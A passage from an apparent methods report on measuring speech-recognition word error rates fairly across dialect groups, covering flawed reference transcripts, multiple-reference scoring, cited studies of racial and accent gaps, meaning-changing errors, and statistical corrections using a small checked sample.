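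An evaluator with 20,000 differing words to sort can make an estimate by listening to a random sample of 400 for each group of speakers. If 60 of a group's 400 are mishearings, the estimated share among all of that group's disagreements is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 19%. But correcting the whole reference requires listening to every disagreement.

### Scoring against several references

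Suppose a speaker says "Um, I'm gonna tell you, he be at work". One transcriber writes exactly that. Another writes "I'm going to tell you he is at work", and so does the AI. The AI's score depends on what the evaluator does with the two transcripts:

| Reference | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| The exact transcript | 4 in 9 words | 44% |
| The tidied transcript | 0 in 9 words | 0% |
| Either transcript, wherever they differ | 0 in 9 words | 0% |
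| The exact transcript, with "um" optional and "going to" allowed | 1 in 9 words | 11% |

The last score is the only one that counts just the change that matters, from "be" to "is", but someone has to sort the differences before calculating it.

The simplest approach is to score the AI against each transcript and report the range, here 0–44%. This requires no new transcripts, and it shows readers how much the score depends on the choice of reference. But it may not show which system is better. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 ASR models on stuttered speech, once against what the speakers actually produced and once against the same text without the stuttering. The models ranked differently in the two tests. When that happens, the evaluator has to decide which kind of transcript the users need. The true WER may also lie outside the range, because all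 the references may share a mistake.

Another approach is to count the AI as correct wherever it matches any of the references. McNamara and colleagues did this with two human transcripts, one verbatim and one lightly tidied, of 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls. On the podcasts, OpenAI's system had a WER of 11.2% against the verbatim transcript and 5.5% when either transcript was accepted. Cleaning up the texts by rule would be cheaper, but removing fillers, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" lowered the WER against the verbatim transcript only to 9.2%.

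On the earnings calls, the choice of method also changed the winner:

| System | Verbatim reference | Tidied reference | Either | Only where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 7.7% | 14.6% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Rev, tidied setting | 14.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

One of Rev's two settings does best against either reference alone, but OpenAI's system does best when both are used. The researchers all worked for Rev, which had also supplied the human transcripts, so they had no obvious motive to produce this result. They conclude that Rev's system was better at matching a style and OpenAI's was better at getting the content right.

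Adding references can only make this kind of score more lenient:

WER against any of the references ≤ the lowest WER against a single reference

(The inequality is also a useful check on the software. One system in the experiment scored 15.7% against either transcript but 8.3% against the tidied one, because it had invented a long passage in one file and the alignment program, which takes shortcuts, went wrong.)

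Accepting either reference is a problem when one of them contains a mistake. If one transcriber wrote "been" and the other "Ben", an AI is marked correct for either, and McNamara and colleagues warn that the method masks human error in this way. It could also hide a gap between groups. Suppose an AI writes "Ben" for a stressed "been" in ten places, and one of the two transcribers made the same mistake in six of them. The method would count only four of the AI's ten mistakes. Transcribers presumably disagree less about mainstream speakers, so fewer of the AI's mistakes on their speech would go uncounted, and the measured gap would shrink even though the AI was no more accurate.

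The evaluator should first sort the disagreements and accept only the style variants. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) provides software that lets annotators write the acceptable alternatives into the reference in brackets and, where they can't make out the speech, put in a symbol that matches anything. Sedukhin and Kostin advise against using the symbol when the right words are known, for example from a text the speaker read out, and note that frequent use lowers the WER considerably. An evaluator comparing two groups should check that the symbol isn't much more common in one group's references.

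Listing variants is most useful for speech without a settled spelling. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Chinese dialects have no standard writing system, so annotators often spelled them roughly by sound. Several spellings may then be reasonable, and scoring against only one of them is unfair to a system that chose another. AAE mostly uses ordinary English spelling, but the same problem can come up with words like "tryna" and "finna".

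Replacing variants with a single standard form is riskier than accepting each of them. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) tried this with Faetar, which has no standard spelling. An expert grouped the variant spellings of each word, and the researchers replaced each group with one spelling. Training and testing a system on the new transcripts raised its error rate, counted in individual speech sounds, from 31.6% to 36.2%. Even a system trained on the old transcripts had an error rate of 33.8% when scored against the new ones, probably because it transcribed the sounds in the recording and the new transcripts had different ones.

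Two other measures avoid the question of style, but each misses some errors. The table's last column counts only passages where both human transcripts agree. For dialect speech, this excludes places where one transcriber wrote "been" and the other "Ben", but keeps those where both wrongly wrote "Ben". Wagner and colleagues propose measuring only the share of content words the AI missed. By that measure, "I was not at home" is a perfect transcript of "I was at home", since none of the speaker's words are missing.

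### How a vote can confirm a shared mistake

With three or more transcripts, the evaluator can take a majority vote on each word. McNamara and colleagues suggest a similar method to correct human errors instead of masking them. Voting works well for random slips. If three transcribers each get 10% of words wrong, independently, at least two of them are wrong on only 2.8% of words (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

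Suppose three transcribers hear "That cop partner been got transferred", and all three write "Ben" because none of them knows stressed "been". A majority vote would choose the wrong word. If a fourth transcriber knew the construction, like the court reporter who got it right every time according to Jones and Kalbfeld, the other three would still outvote them.

Voting can even make reference errors more unevenly divided between groups of speakers. Suppose each of three transcribers gets 4% of mainstream speakers' words wrong through independent slips. For AAE speakers they make slips at the same rate, but all three also make the same mistake on a further 12% of words, for a total of 16%. Voting reduces the error rate to 0.5% at most for mainstream speakers, but only to about 12% for AAE speakers. The error rate in the AAE references therefore goes from four times that in the mainstream references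 to more than 25 times.

A vote treats all the transcribers as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that doesn't. It can start from the majority's answers and use them to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the most probable answers, giving more weight to the people who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* used such a model to combine three researchers' labels for the topic and format of radio segments.

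The model assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If t is the true word and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the words that three transcribers wrote, then

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | t) = P(x₁ | t) × P(x₂ | t) × P(x₃ | t)

Suppose the only options are "been" and "Ben", both equally likely in advance, and the model estimates that each transcriber is 95% accurate. If all three transcribers write "Ben", the model calculates the probability of "Ben" as 0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.05³), which is over 99.9%. But if the three share a gap in their knowledge, the second and third transcripts add almost no evidence to the first.

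Adding one well-informed transcriber may not help. Suppose the recordings contain 100 places where somebody says "been" or "Ben":

| What the speaker said | Places | Three transcribers write | The fourth writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstressed "been" | 60 | been | been |
| The name "Ben" | 20 | Ben | Ben |
| Stressed "been" | 20 | Ben | been |

Starting from the majority transcript, which has "Ben" in 40 places, the model estimates that three transcribers never make a mistake and that the fourth, who was in fact right throughout, gets the name wrong in 20 of the 40. Repeating the calculation doesn't change this estimate. The model gives almost no weight to the correct explanation, that three people made the same mistake in the same 20 places, because that would be extremely unlikely if their mistakes were independent.

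The remedy is to give the model some answers that don't come from the transcribers. If all four also transcribe 20 sentences with stressed "been" from a known script, the evaluator can set the script's words as the correct answers for those sentences, and the three will turn out to be unreliable on this construction. Some versions of the model allow for correlated mistakes, but without outside information they can't distinguish three people who are all right from three who are all wrong.

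Expert adjudication, in which someone who knows the dialect decides each disagreement, is the most accurate way to settle disputed words, but also the most expensive. It also misses errors that all the transcribers share, because the expert never sees a passage where everyone mistakenly wrote "Ben".

Comparing the reference with the output of several ASR systems will identify more passages to review. Sedukhin and Kostin did this with 92 Russian recordings that one annotator had transcribed and another had checked. Wherever many systems made the same apparent mistake, a person rechecked the reference, which revealed misspellings and missing acceptable alternatives. With dialect, this check could introduce errors. If the reference correctly has "been" and every system has "Ben", the comparison will flag the correct word, and a reviewer who doesn't know the construction may change it.

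### When the transcripts agree

The two human transcripts of the religious radio clips differed by only 2.57% WER, a small fraction of the difference between any two human transcripts of the CORAAL interviews. Part of the reason is probably that much of religious radio is planned speech, spoken clearly into a good microphone. The ASR system's results fit this explanation, with a WER of 3.9% on sermons and services but 7.6% on programmes with callers or audience participation. The comparison between human transcripts also covered only an hour and a half of audio.

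The 2.57% difference between the two transcripts leaves out mistakes that both transcribers made, so it doesn't establish that the radio references are about 97% accurate or better. Each difference shows only that at least one transcriber made an error or chose another style. Suppose one word in twenty on these stations comes in sentences like the ones in the Philadelphia experiment, and both transcribers make identical mistakes on 17% of those words. Then 0.85% of all the words (0.05 × 17%) are wrong in both transcripts, and none of those errors count toward the 2.57%.

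The corpus includes gospel stations, so some speakers probably use AAE. Its makers break down the ASR system's errors by region, waveband, station ownership, sound quality and programme type, but not by speakers' race or dialect.

The evaluator therefore has to check some of the passages on which the transcripts agree. They can search the AAE speakers' transcripts for words that often replace dialect forms, such as "Ben", "can" and "don't", and have a tested listener hear each place without seeing the text. This only finds mistakes that someone thought to look for, so the listener should also hear a random sample of agreed passages from each group. If the listener finds no shared errors in a sample of 300 from one group, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that group's agreed passages contain one, provided the listener doesn't miss the same errors as the transcribers.

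## Comparing an AI's errors between groups of speakers

A separate WER for each group of speakers is easy to calculate, but differences between the WERs are harder to explain. The groups often come from different places, the interviewers may have used different equipment, and different people may have written the reference transcripts.

### The 2020 comparison of five systems

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested the ASR systems of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers were from CORAAL's recordings in Princeville (North Carolina), Washington DC and Rochester (New York). The white speakers were from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, and their interviews were from the Voices of California collection. The researchers cut the interviews into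 snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and compared 2,141 from each group.

The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best overall, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. These averages don't show how often a transcript had too many errors to be useful. The WER, averaged over the five systems, was above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets but only 1.6% of the white speakers'.

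The gap followed dialect more closely than race. A linguist counted features of AAE in 150 of the snippets, covering both grammar and pronunciation:

| Place | AAE features per 100 words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 19 | 38% |
| Washington DC | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento (white speakers) | not counted | 18% |

The systems did almost as well for Black speakers in Rochester as for white speakers in Sacramento. An average for "Black speakers" therefore depends heavily on which towns the speakers come from. The Rochester sample has only 13 speakers, so we can't tell whether results would be similar in other towns.

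### What matching and identical phrases rule out

Koenecke and colleagues matched snippets from the two groups on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They used a statistical model to estimate from these three facts how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, then paired snippets with nearly the same estimate. Without matching, a group could have looked worse just because it had more men, since the average WER was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women.

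Matching doesn't remove differences that the model leaves out. All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California. The Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. The references also came from two separate projects, whose transcribers may have differed in accuracy and style. Koenecke and colleagues reduced the differences in style by standardising some spellings, but also changed "tryna" to "trying to", which can hide a difference in meaning.

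Errors in the references are unlikely to have created the whole gap. By the rule for measured gaps, the gap's direction is in doubt only if the error rates of the two sets of references add up to 16 percentage points or more. Such high error rates are unlikely for CORAAL, whose transcribers knew AAE. The size of the gap is less certain. Suppose 5% of the words in the CORAAL references and 2% in the Californian ones were wrong. The true gap would be 13 points if the systems repeated none of those errors, and 19 points if they repeated all of them.

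The researchers also found 206 pairs of identical short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", each said by a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. Averaged over the five systems, the WER on these phrases was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference must come from how the speakers sounded or from the recordings. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the systems had trouble with the sounds of AAE rather than its grammar or vocabulary.

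The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the test provides little evidence about grammar. It included only phrases that both groups used, which excludes "he be at work" and most other sentences with distinctive AAE grammar. The gap was also smaller, at 10 points instead of the full comparison's 16, although the ratio was still about two to one.

For their second argument, Koenecke and colleagues measured how well language models could predict each word in the human transcripts from the words before it. The Black speakers' words were easier to predict on average, perhaps because these speakers used fewer different words. But "he a pastor" was much harder for GPT-2, one of the models, to predict than "he's a pastor". The average can hide this because grammatical features were rare, at about one per 94 words in the snippets the linguist checked. These features could therefore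 cause many errors where they occur and still add little to the overall WER.

The phrases are also identical only in the transcripts, and the speakers' words may have differed. If a transcriber had changed "and he a good" to "and he is a good", the phrase might have matched one from a white speaker, and a system that correctly left out "is" would have been marked wrong. This should be uncommon in CORAAL, whose rules preserve the speaker's grammar, but it would be a greater risk with references from a commercial service.

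*It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) compared Black and white mathematics tutors in a later experiment with stricter controls. It also matched phrases on background noise, and cut each phrase out of the recording so that the surrounding words couldn't affect the transcription. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 still had a higher error rate for the Black tutors (46%) than for the white tutors (41%). The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of reference words plus any inserted words, so it can't exceed 100%. Both rates are high partly because short, isolated fragments are hard to recognise.

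### The gap in newer systems

The figures of 35% and 19% describe systems from around 2019, not the current state of the technology. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap between accents has closed since then. They ran 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER.

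The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, had a gap of 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period. In the other, the system that did best on the accent transcribed least accurately still had a gap of 10 points.

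Most of the speakers were reading a text aloud, so transcribers' mishearings can explain little of the gap. Readers' slips may explain some of it if people reading in a second language depart from the text more often. Choosing the worst of up to 22 accents also makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical accent. With only 16 systems, a correlation with release date has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. The results show that large gaps persisted in 2025, but they don't rule out slow progress.

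Newer systems can also be much worse than older ones for a particular accent. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS, from 2023, had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper for speakers whose first language is Nkore. Developers may not notice. Of the 61 evaluations on English test sets that Metzger and colleagues counted in the developers' own reports, only 12 used a set designed to include several accents. An organisation that changes supplier or installs a new version should therefore repeat its comparison between groups.

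Metzger and colleagues didn't test African American English (AAE). Walker's 2026 experiment did, but the size of the gap hasn't been published. Ezema and colleagues found a word error rate of 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white tutors in ordinary tutoring sessions, but they used Whisper large-v2, which dates from 2022. An evaluator should therefore expect a current system to do worse with AAE, and measure how much worse on the recordings the system will be used for.

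### Finding the cause of a gap

A developer can't tell from a gap in WER what to fix. To find the cause, an evaluator can take one dialect feature at a time and, in the places where speakers could have used it, compare the AI's errors when they did and when they didn't.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, did this for consonant cluster reduction, as when "test" sounds like "tes", and for dropping "is" or "are", as in "they almost alike". They ran five openly available systems on 10,036 stretches of speech from CORAAL, each between two pauses. The systems were fairly old or small, and included the smallest English version of Whisper.

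Dropping the verb was associated with a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the system. Reduced clusters made all five systems less likely to get the affected word right. They raised the WER by at most three points, however, and for four of the systems this increase disappeared in stricter analyses. When both features occurred together, their effects roughly added up. The researchers found no sign that either feature increased the other's effect, but they couldn't rule out a moderate increase.

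The two results aren't directly comparable, because CORAAL's spelling rules treat the features differently. The reference has "test" even if the speaker said "tes", so a system that writes "tes" is marked wrong for transcribing the sound faithfully. A dropped verb, by contrast, stays out of the reference, so a system that adds "are" has made an error. If the transcribers had standardised the grammar, the scores would be reversed:

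| Reference | WER if the AI writes "They almost alike" | WER if the AI writes "They are almost alike" |
|---|---|---|
| They almost alike (as spoken) | 0% | 33% |
| They are almost alike (standardised) | 25% | 0% |

Scoring against the standardised reference misses the error the evaluator wanted to count and penalises the system that transcribed the sentence correctly. Evaluators therefore can't measure how an AI handles dialect grammar if the transcribers have replaced that grammar with standard forms in the references.

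Even with good references, a high WER when a speaker drops a verb doesn't necessarily mean that the system failed to recognize the spoken words. If the system adds a missing "is" to an eight-word stretch of speech, the WER rises by 12.5 points, about as much as the whole effect of a dropped verb. Mojarad and Tang didn't check what the systems wrote in place of the missing verb. But they found that the systems were less likely to transcribe words with consonant clusters correctly when a verb was missing elsewhere in the same stretch, so grammar corrections probably don't explain the whole effect.

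Both estimates have other weaknesses. The clusters were labeled as reduced or full by software, whose labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of a sample and another's on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Wrong labels make the two kinds of cluster look more alike, so the real effect is probably larger than the measured one. The sentences with and without a verb also tended to come from different parts of CORAAL, so some of the 10 to 14 points may be due to differences between the recordings.

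A feature's contribution to the overall gap depends on how common it is and how much it raises the WER when it occurs. A feature that adds 12 points to the WER of sentences containing it, but occurs in only 5% of sentences, adds 0.6 points overall. A feature that adds one point and occurs in 60% of sentences contributes the same amount. (These frequencies are invented.) A developer who wants to lower the WER could work on either, while a lawyer might care more about the rarer feature if the errors it causes change the meaning of a witness's testimony in the transcript.

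*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids one problem with the 2020 comparison by recording all its speakers in one region, the Pacific Northwest. The 16 speakers, four from each ethnic group, read listed words in the frame "write ... today". In tests run in 2022, the average WER across four commercial systems was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Chicano speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. IBM's system had the same WER, 21%, for African American and white speakers.

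Scott and colleagues then checked which errors fell on words with one of eleven pronunciation features. They conclude that differences in vowels, such as "pen" sounding like "pin", drive the extra errors for African American speakers, but their counts are too small to support this. They give error counts for only three of the features, which account for 13 of the 1,854 errors in Apple's transcripts of the African American speakers, or less than 1%. The other features may matter more. They also can't compare the effects of pronunciation and grammar, because everyone read the same words in the same frame.

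Another problem with their measure of sound errors is that it compares the sounds the speaker made with the dictionary pronunciation of the word the AI wrote. If a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin", an AI that wrongly writes "pin" has no errors by this measure, and an AI that correctly writes "pen" has one. To find out whether a pronunciation causes mistakes, an evaluator should compare the AI's words with the speaker's words, and use the sounds only to sort the results.

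### Counting the errors that change the meaning

Two groups can have the same WER while one of them gets much more harmful errors. An evaluator can check this by having people judge each error. Harrington and colleagues did so for the substitutions in their thirteen British recordings, asking whether the new words kept the meaning, whether they made sense in context, and how similar they sounded to the original. These are three of their examples:

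| The speaker said | The software wrote | Same meaning? | Makes sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| haven't we? | don't we? | Yes | Yes |
| You support Leicester | You sport less time | No | No |
| I did look at that | I didn't look at that | No | Yes |

They counted 1,341 errors, about 10% of the transcripts' content, and 59% of these were substitutions. Only 11.5% of the substitutions kept the meaning and 88.5% changed it. More than half of those that changed it were nonsense in context, which at least gives a reader some warning. The most dangerous were the plausible ones, the 26.5% of substitutions that changed the meaning but looked and sounded right. They amount to about 210 errors in some 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three per minute. (The true number may be higher, as priming by the software's draft could have hidden others from the researchers.)

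The 88.5% figure isn't the share of substitutions that would harm someone, because the coding has only two categories for meaning. A small change of tense counts the same as turning "did" into "didn't". The figure also leaves out deletions and insertions, which an evaluator should judge as well. The software skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, and in another place it turned "York" into "New York".

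Harrington and colleagues had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so their results don't show whether dialect speakers get more of the harmful errors. To find out, an evaluator should report meaning-changing errors per 1,000 spoken words rather than as a share of all errors. If 40% of errors change the meaning in both groups, but one group has twice as many errors per word, the shares will be equal even though that group has twice the rate of meaning-changing errors.

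The judgements are partly subjective, and Harrington and colleagues call for a more systematic method. A coder who doesn't know AAE's habitual "be" would accept "he is at work" as a harmless standardisation of "he be at work", and would make such mistakes only for AAE speakers. Coders should therefore know the dialect. They should also work without being told which system produced the transcript.

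Two people should code the same sample here too, but their raw agreement can be misleading when most errors fall into one category. If each coder independently says that 88.5% of substitutions change the meaning, they will agree about 80% of the time by chance (0.885² + 0.115² ≈ 0.80). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

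Here, 90% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.5, meaning the coders achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. The evaluator should calculate kappa separately for each group, because the coders may find one dialect harder to judge.

Automatic meaning scores such as SemDist and BERTScore are cheaper. They treat the two lists of numbers that stand for the texts as vectors, a and b, and calculate how closely these point in the same direction:

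similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction, but no natural threshold marks when a difference becomes serious. The models that produce the vectors may also have been trained on little AAE. Mojarad and Tang cite research which found that AAE made up at most 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text.

Before relying on such a score, an evaluator can test it on pairs that differ in known ways. Half of the pairs should contain a harmless change, such as "gonna" to "going to", and half a small but serious one, such as "he be at work" to "he is at work" or "can" to "can't". If the score doesn't rate the serious changes as larger, it can't replace the human coders, but it may still help them find the worst passages first.

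### When other software uses the transcript

Often nobody reads the full transcript, because another program summarises or grades it. Errors can then affect people in ways that WER doesn't show. Ezema and colleagues studied a system that records online tutoring sessions, transcribes them with Whisper and counts the tutor's "talk moves". These are remarks that education researchers consider good teaching, such as asking pupils to explain their reasoning. The tutors' coaches see the results.

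Experts first marked the talk moves by hand, working from human transcripts. The researchers then ran the automatic classifier on human transcripts and on Whisper's. The table shows the share of tutors' utterances that contained a talk move:

| Method | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, human transcripts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Classifier, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Classifier, Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

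With Whisper's transcripts, the Black tutors' lead almost disappeared, so a coach using the system would have seen two groups of about equal quality. The classifier found about a fifth fewer talk moves for the Black tutors than it had in the human transcripts, but only about a tenth fewer for the white tutors.

The evidence for the original lead is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from 26 tutors, and the difference in the experts' coding was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Although the classifier's difference was significant with human transcripts and not with Whisper's, the two results may not differ significantly from each other. The experts also relied on human transcripts, so if the transcribers misheard Black tutors more often, the experts may have missed some of those tutors' talk moves, and the true lead could be larger.

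Ezema and colleagues tried to repair the system by training Whisper further on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors. On the recordings used for the talk moves, this reduced the WER from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The classifier's accuracy improved for Black tutors and stayed the same for white tutors. But a seven-point gap in WER remained, and the classifier still seemed more likely to misclassify Black tutors' utterances, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). An evaluator should therefore test the final product as well as the transcript, by comparing the product's results from the AI transcript with its results from a trusted reference for each group.

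### What to report for each group

A report should give the gap both in percentage points and as a ratio, because the two can change differently. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch system on more varied versions of its recordings. On read speech, the average WER of children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers fell from 40.0% to 37.2%, while that of standard adult speakers fell from 9.5% to 6.9%. The gap hardly changed in points, but it grew from 3.2 to 4.4 times the standard speakers' WER, so the system became less fair only by the relative measure.

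An evaluation has to report each group's WER alongside the gap. In another of their tests, a small version of Whisper had the smallest gap of any system they compared, at less than two points, but only because it also did badly with the standard speakers. Its WER was 54% for the standard speakers and averaged 56% for the other groups.

Patel and colleagues also warn against relying on averages, and recommend giving the median and the spread. The evaluator should treat each speaker as one unit when calculating the spread and the margin of error. Ten snippets from one person tend to share that person's difficulties, so they provide less information about the group than one snippet each from ten people. If each group has 40 speakers, and the standard deviation of the speakers' WERs is 7 points in one group and 2 in the other, the margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(7²/40 + 2²/40), or about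 2.3 points.

The report should also describe how the speakers were talking. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-served US dialects, who described switching dialect or over-pronouncing words to make voice technology work. Recordings of people talking to a device may therefore give a lower WER than their ordinary speech would, and the WER would not reflect the extra effort the speakers made.

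Here is an invented example of the main results:

| | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers and words | 40 and 60,000 | 40 and 60,000 |
| Transcribers' error rate on a known script | 5% | 2% |
| Words marked unclear in the reference | 3% | 1% |
| WER | 12% | 6% |
| Substitutions, deletions and insertions per 1,000 words | 70, 40, 10 | 35, 20, 5 |
| Median speaker's WER, with the middle half of speakers | 10% (7–15%) | 6% (5–7%) |
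| Speakers with a WER above 20% | 6 | 0 |
| Meaning-changing errors per 1,000 words | 50 | 15 |
| Meaning-changing errors that look and sound plausible, per 1,000 words | 20 | 4 |
| Dropped "is" or "are": left out, added, other error | 110, 70, 20 | too few to count |

In the text, the evaluator should add that the gap is 6 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 8.3) and that the WER is twice as high for AAE speakers. The evaluator should also state where and when the recordings were made, how speakers were assigned to groups, and whether the same people transcribed both groups' recordings. The AI's version and the rules for spelling and standardising should be included too.

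In this example, the WER is twice as high for AAE speakers, but plausible errors that change the meaning are five times as common. Someone searching the transcripts for topics could reasonably rely on the WER, but anyone quoting from them without listening to the recording should pay more attention to the plausible errors. The 6-point gap is still uncorrected for mistakes in the references. With transcriber error rates of 5% and 2%, those mistakes could shift the gap by several points in either direction.

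## Correcting the comparison with a small checked sample

A trusted reference, made with extra care by several people who know the dialect, is usually too expensive for a whole test set. But an evaluator who can afford one for some of the recordings can use it to estimate how much errors in the ordinary reference have shifted each group's WER, and correct for the shift.

### Calculating the correction

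1. Score the AI on all the recordings against the ordinary reference. This gives the full-set WER.
2. Within each group of speakers, choose part of the recordings at random. This is the checked sample.
3. Have a trusted reference made for the sample by people who see neither the AI's output nor the ordinary reference.
4. Score the AI's existing output for the sample twice, once against each reference, with the same rules for spelling and style.
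5. Add the difference between these two scores to the full-set WER:

corrected WER = full-set WER + (trusted WER on the sample − ordinary WER on the sample)

Here is an invented example:

| | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, ordinary reference | 14% | 6% |
| Sample, ordinary reference | 15% | 6% |
| Sample, trusted reference | 9% | 5% |
| Correction | −6 points | −1 point |
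| Corrected WER | 8% | 5% |

The gap between the groups falls from 8 points to 3. More than half of the measured gap came from errors in the reference transcripts, which often got AAE speakers' words wrong where the AI got them right.

The correction can also go the other way. Suppose a second AI system has learned from transcripts with the same faults as the ordinary reference:

| | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers |
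|---|---|---|
| Full set, ordinary reference | 9% | 6% |
| Sample, ordinary reference | 8% | 6% |
| Sample, trusted reference | 14% | 5% |
| Correction | +6 points | −1 point |
| Corrected WER | 15% | 5% |

Now the gap grows from 3 points to 10. An evaluator who used only the ordinary reference would have preferred this system for AAE speakers, even though it makes nearly twice as many errors on their speech as the other system.

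The correction measures the combined effect of the reference's errors and the AI's repetition of them, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many there are of either. Comparing the two references can still help explain the result. If 10% of the AAE speakers' words in the ordinary reference are wrong, an AI that repeated none of those errors could not have scored a WER as low as 8% against it. Lebryk and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that any model with a WER below 3% on VoxPopuli must be reproducing mistakes in the reference.

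In the first example, the AI's WER against the ordinary reference was 15% on the sample and 14% on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly harder recordings. The formula adjusts for this and gives 8%, while simply reporting the trusted WER on the sample would give 9%. A much larger difference between the ordinary WERs, such as 25% on the sample and 14% overall, would be a reason to check whether the sample was really selected at random.

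The sample also has to stay typical of the other recordings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data both to train a prediction model and to correct its predictions makes the model's errors look too small. The same problem would arise here if a developer tuned the AI on the trusted transcripts before scoring it. The AI would then do better on the sample than on the other recordings, and the corrected WER would be too low.

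### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians often have a cheap estimate for everyone in a population and an expensive measurement for only a few people. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described a way to combine the two, called the difference estimator. The formula for the corrected WER is a difference estimator. The cheap estimate is a speaker's WER against the ordinary reference, and the expensive measurement is the same speaker's WER against the trusted one.

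Machine-learning researchers use the same calculation under the name prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a model's predictions for many cases and reliable measurements for few. They average the predictions and subtract the average error found in the measured cases. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas are identical and complains that the newer literature doesn't fully acknowledge this. (Angelopoulos and colleagues do mention it in their paper, which also extends the method to medians and regressions.)

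The two traditions offer the same guarantee. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states that the difference estimator is unbiased however poor the measure it corrects. "Unbiased" means that the errors would average out to zero over many random samples, though the estimate from any single sample can still be off. The estimate is exactly unbiased if the evaluator calculates each speaker's WER and averages the results. If the evaluator instead divides all errors by all words, the estimate is only approximately unbiased, because the two references have different word counts.

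A bad ordinary reference makes the result less precise. If it is so bad that its scores say almost nothing about the trusted ones, the correction can even be noisier than the trusted scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the cheap measure:

corrected WER = trusted WER on the sample + λ × (full-set WER − ordinary WER on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, which gives 9% + (14% − 15%) = 8% for the AAE speakers in the first example. With λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the ordinary reference and gives 9%. The best λ is the covariance between the speakers' two scores divided by the variance of their ordinary scores. An evaluator with only a few checked speakers can't estimate this reliably and may as well use λ = 1.

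### Correcting each group separately

Each group needs its own correction, even though combining their samples would give more data for estimating a single one. Applying the same correction to both groups can't change the difference between their WERs. In the first example, with equal samples, the combined correction would be −3.5 points, the average of −6 and −1. The corrected WERs would be 10.5% for AAE speakers and 2.5% for mainstream speakers, which are both wrong and still 8 points apart.

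Mozer derives this result for experiments in which software grades essays from a treated group and a control group. The remaining bias equals the difference between the two groups' average grading errors, and checking more essays doesn't reduce it. For transcripts, the pooled correction leaves a bias of 5 points no matter how many speakers the evaluator checks.

Another shortcut is to replace the ordinary transcripts with trusted ones wherever they exist and score the full set again. If the sample makes up a tenth of the recordings, this removes only a tenth of the bias. The AAE speakers' WER falls from 14% to 13.4% and the mainstream speakers' from 6% to 5.9%, so the gap narrows only from 8 points to 7.5.

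Each AI system also needs its own correction, because correcting a reference can lower one system's WER and raise another's, as Artificial Analysis found. This takes little extra work, since the same trusted reference can be used for every system.

### Why checking only the disagreements fails

Evaluators could save money by asking a listener to check only the places where the AI and the ordinary reference differ. Suppose the two differ on 1,000 of the 10,000 words that AAE speakers said in the test. The listener finds that the AI was wrong in 600 of these places, so its WER seems to be 6% instead of 10%.

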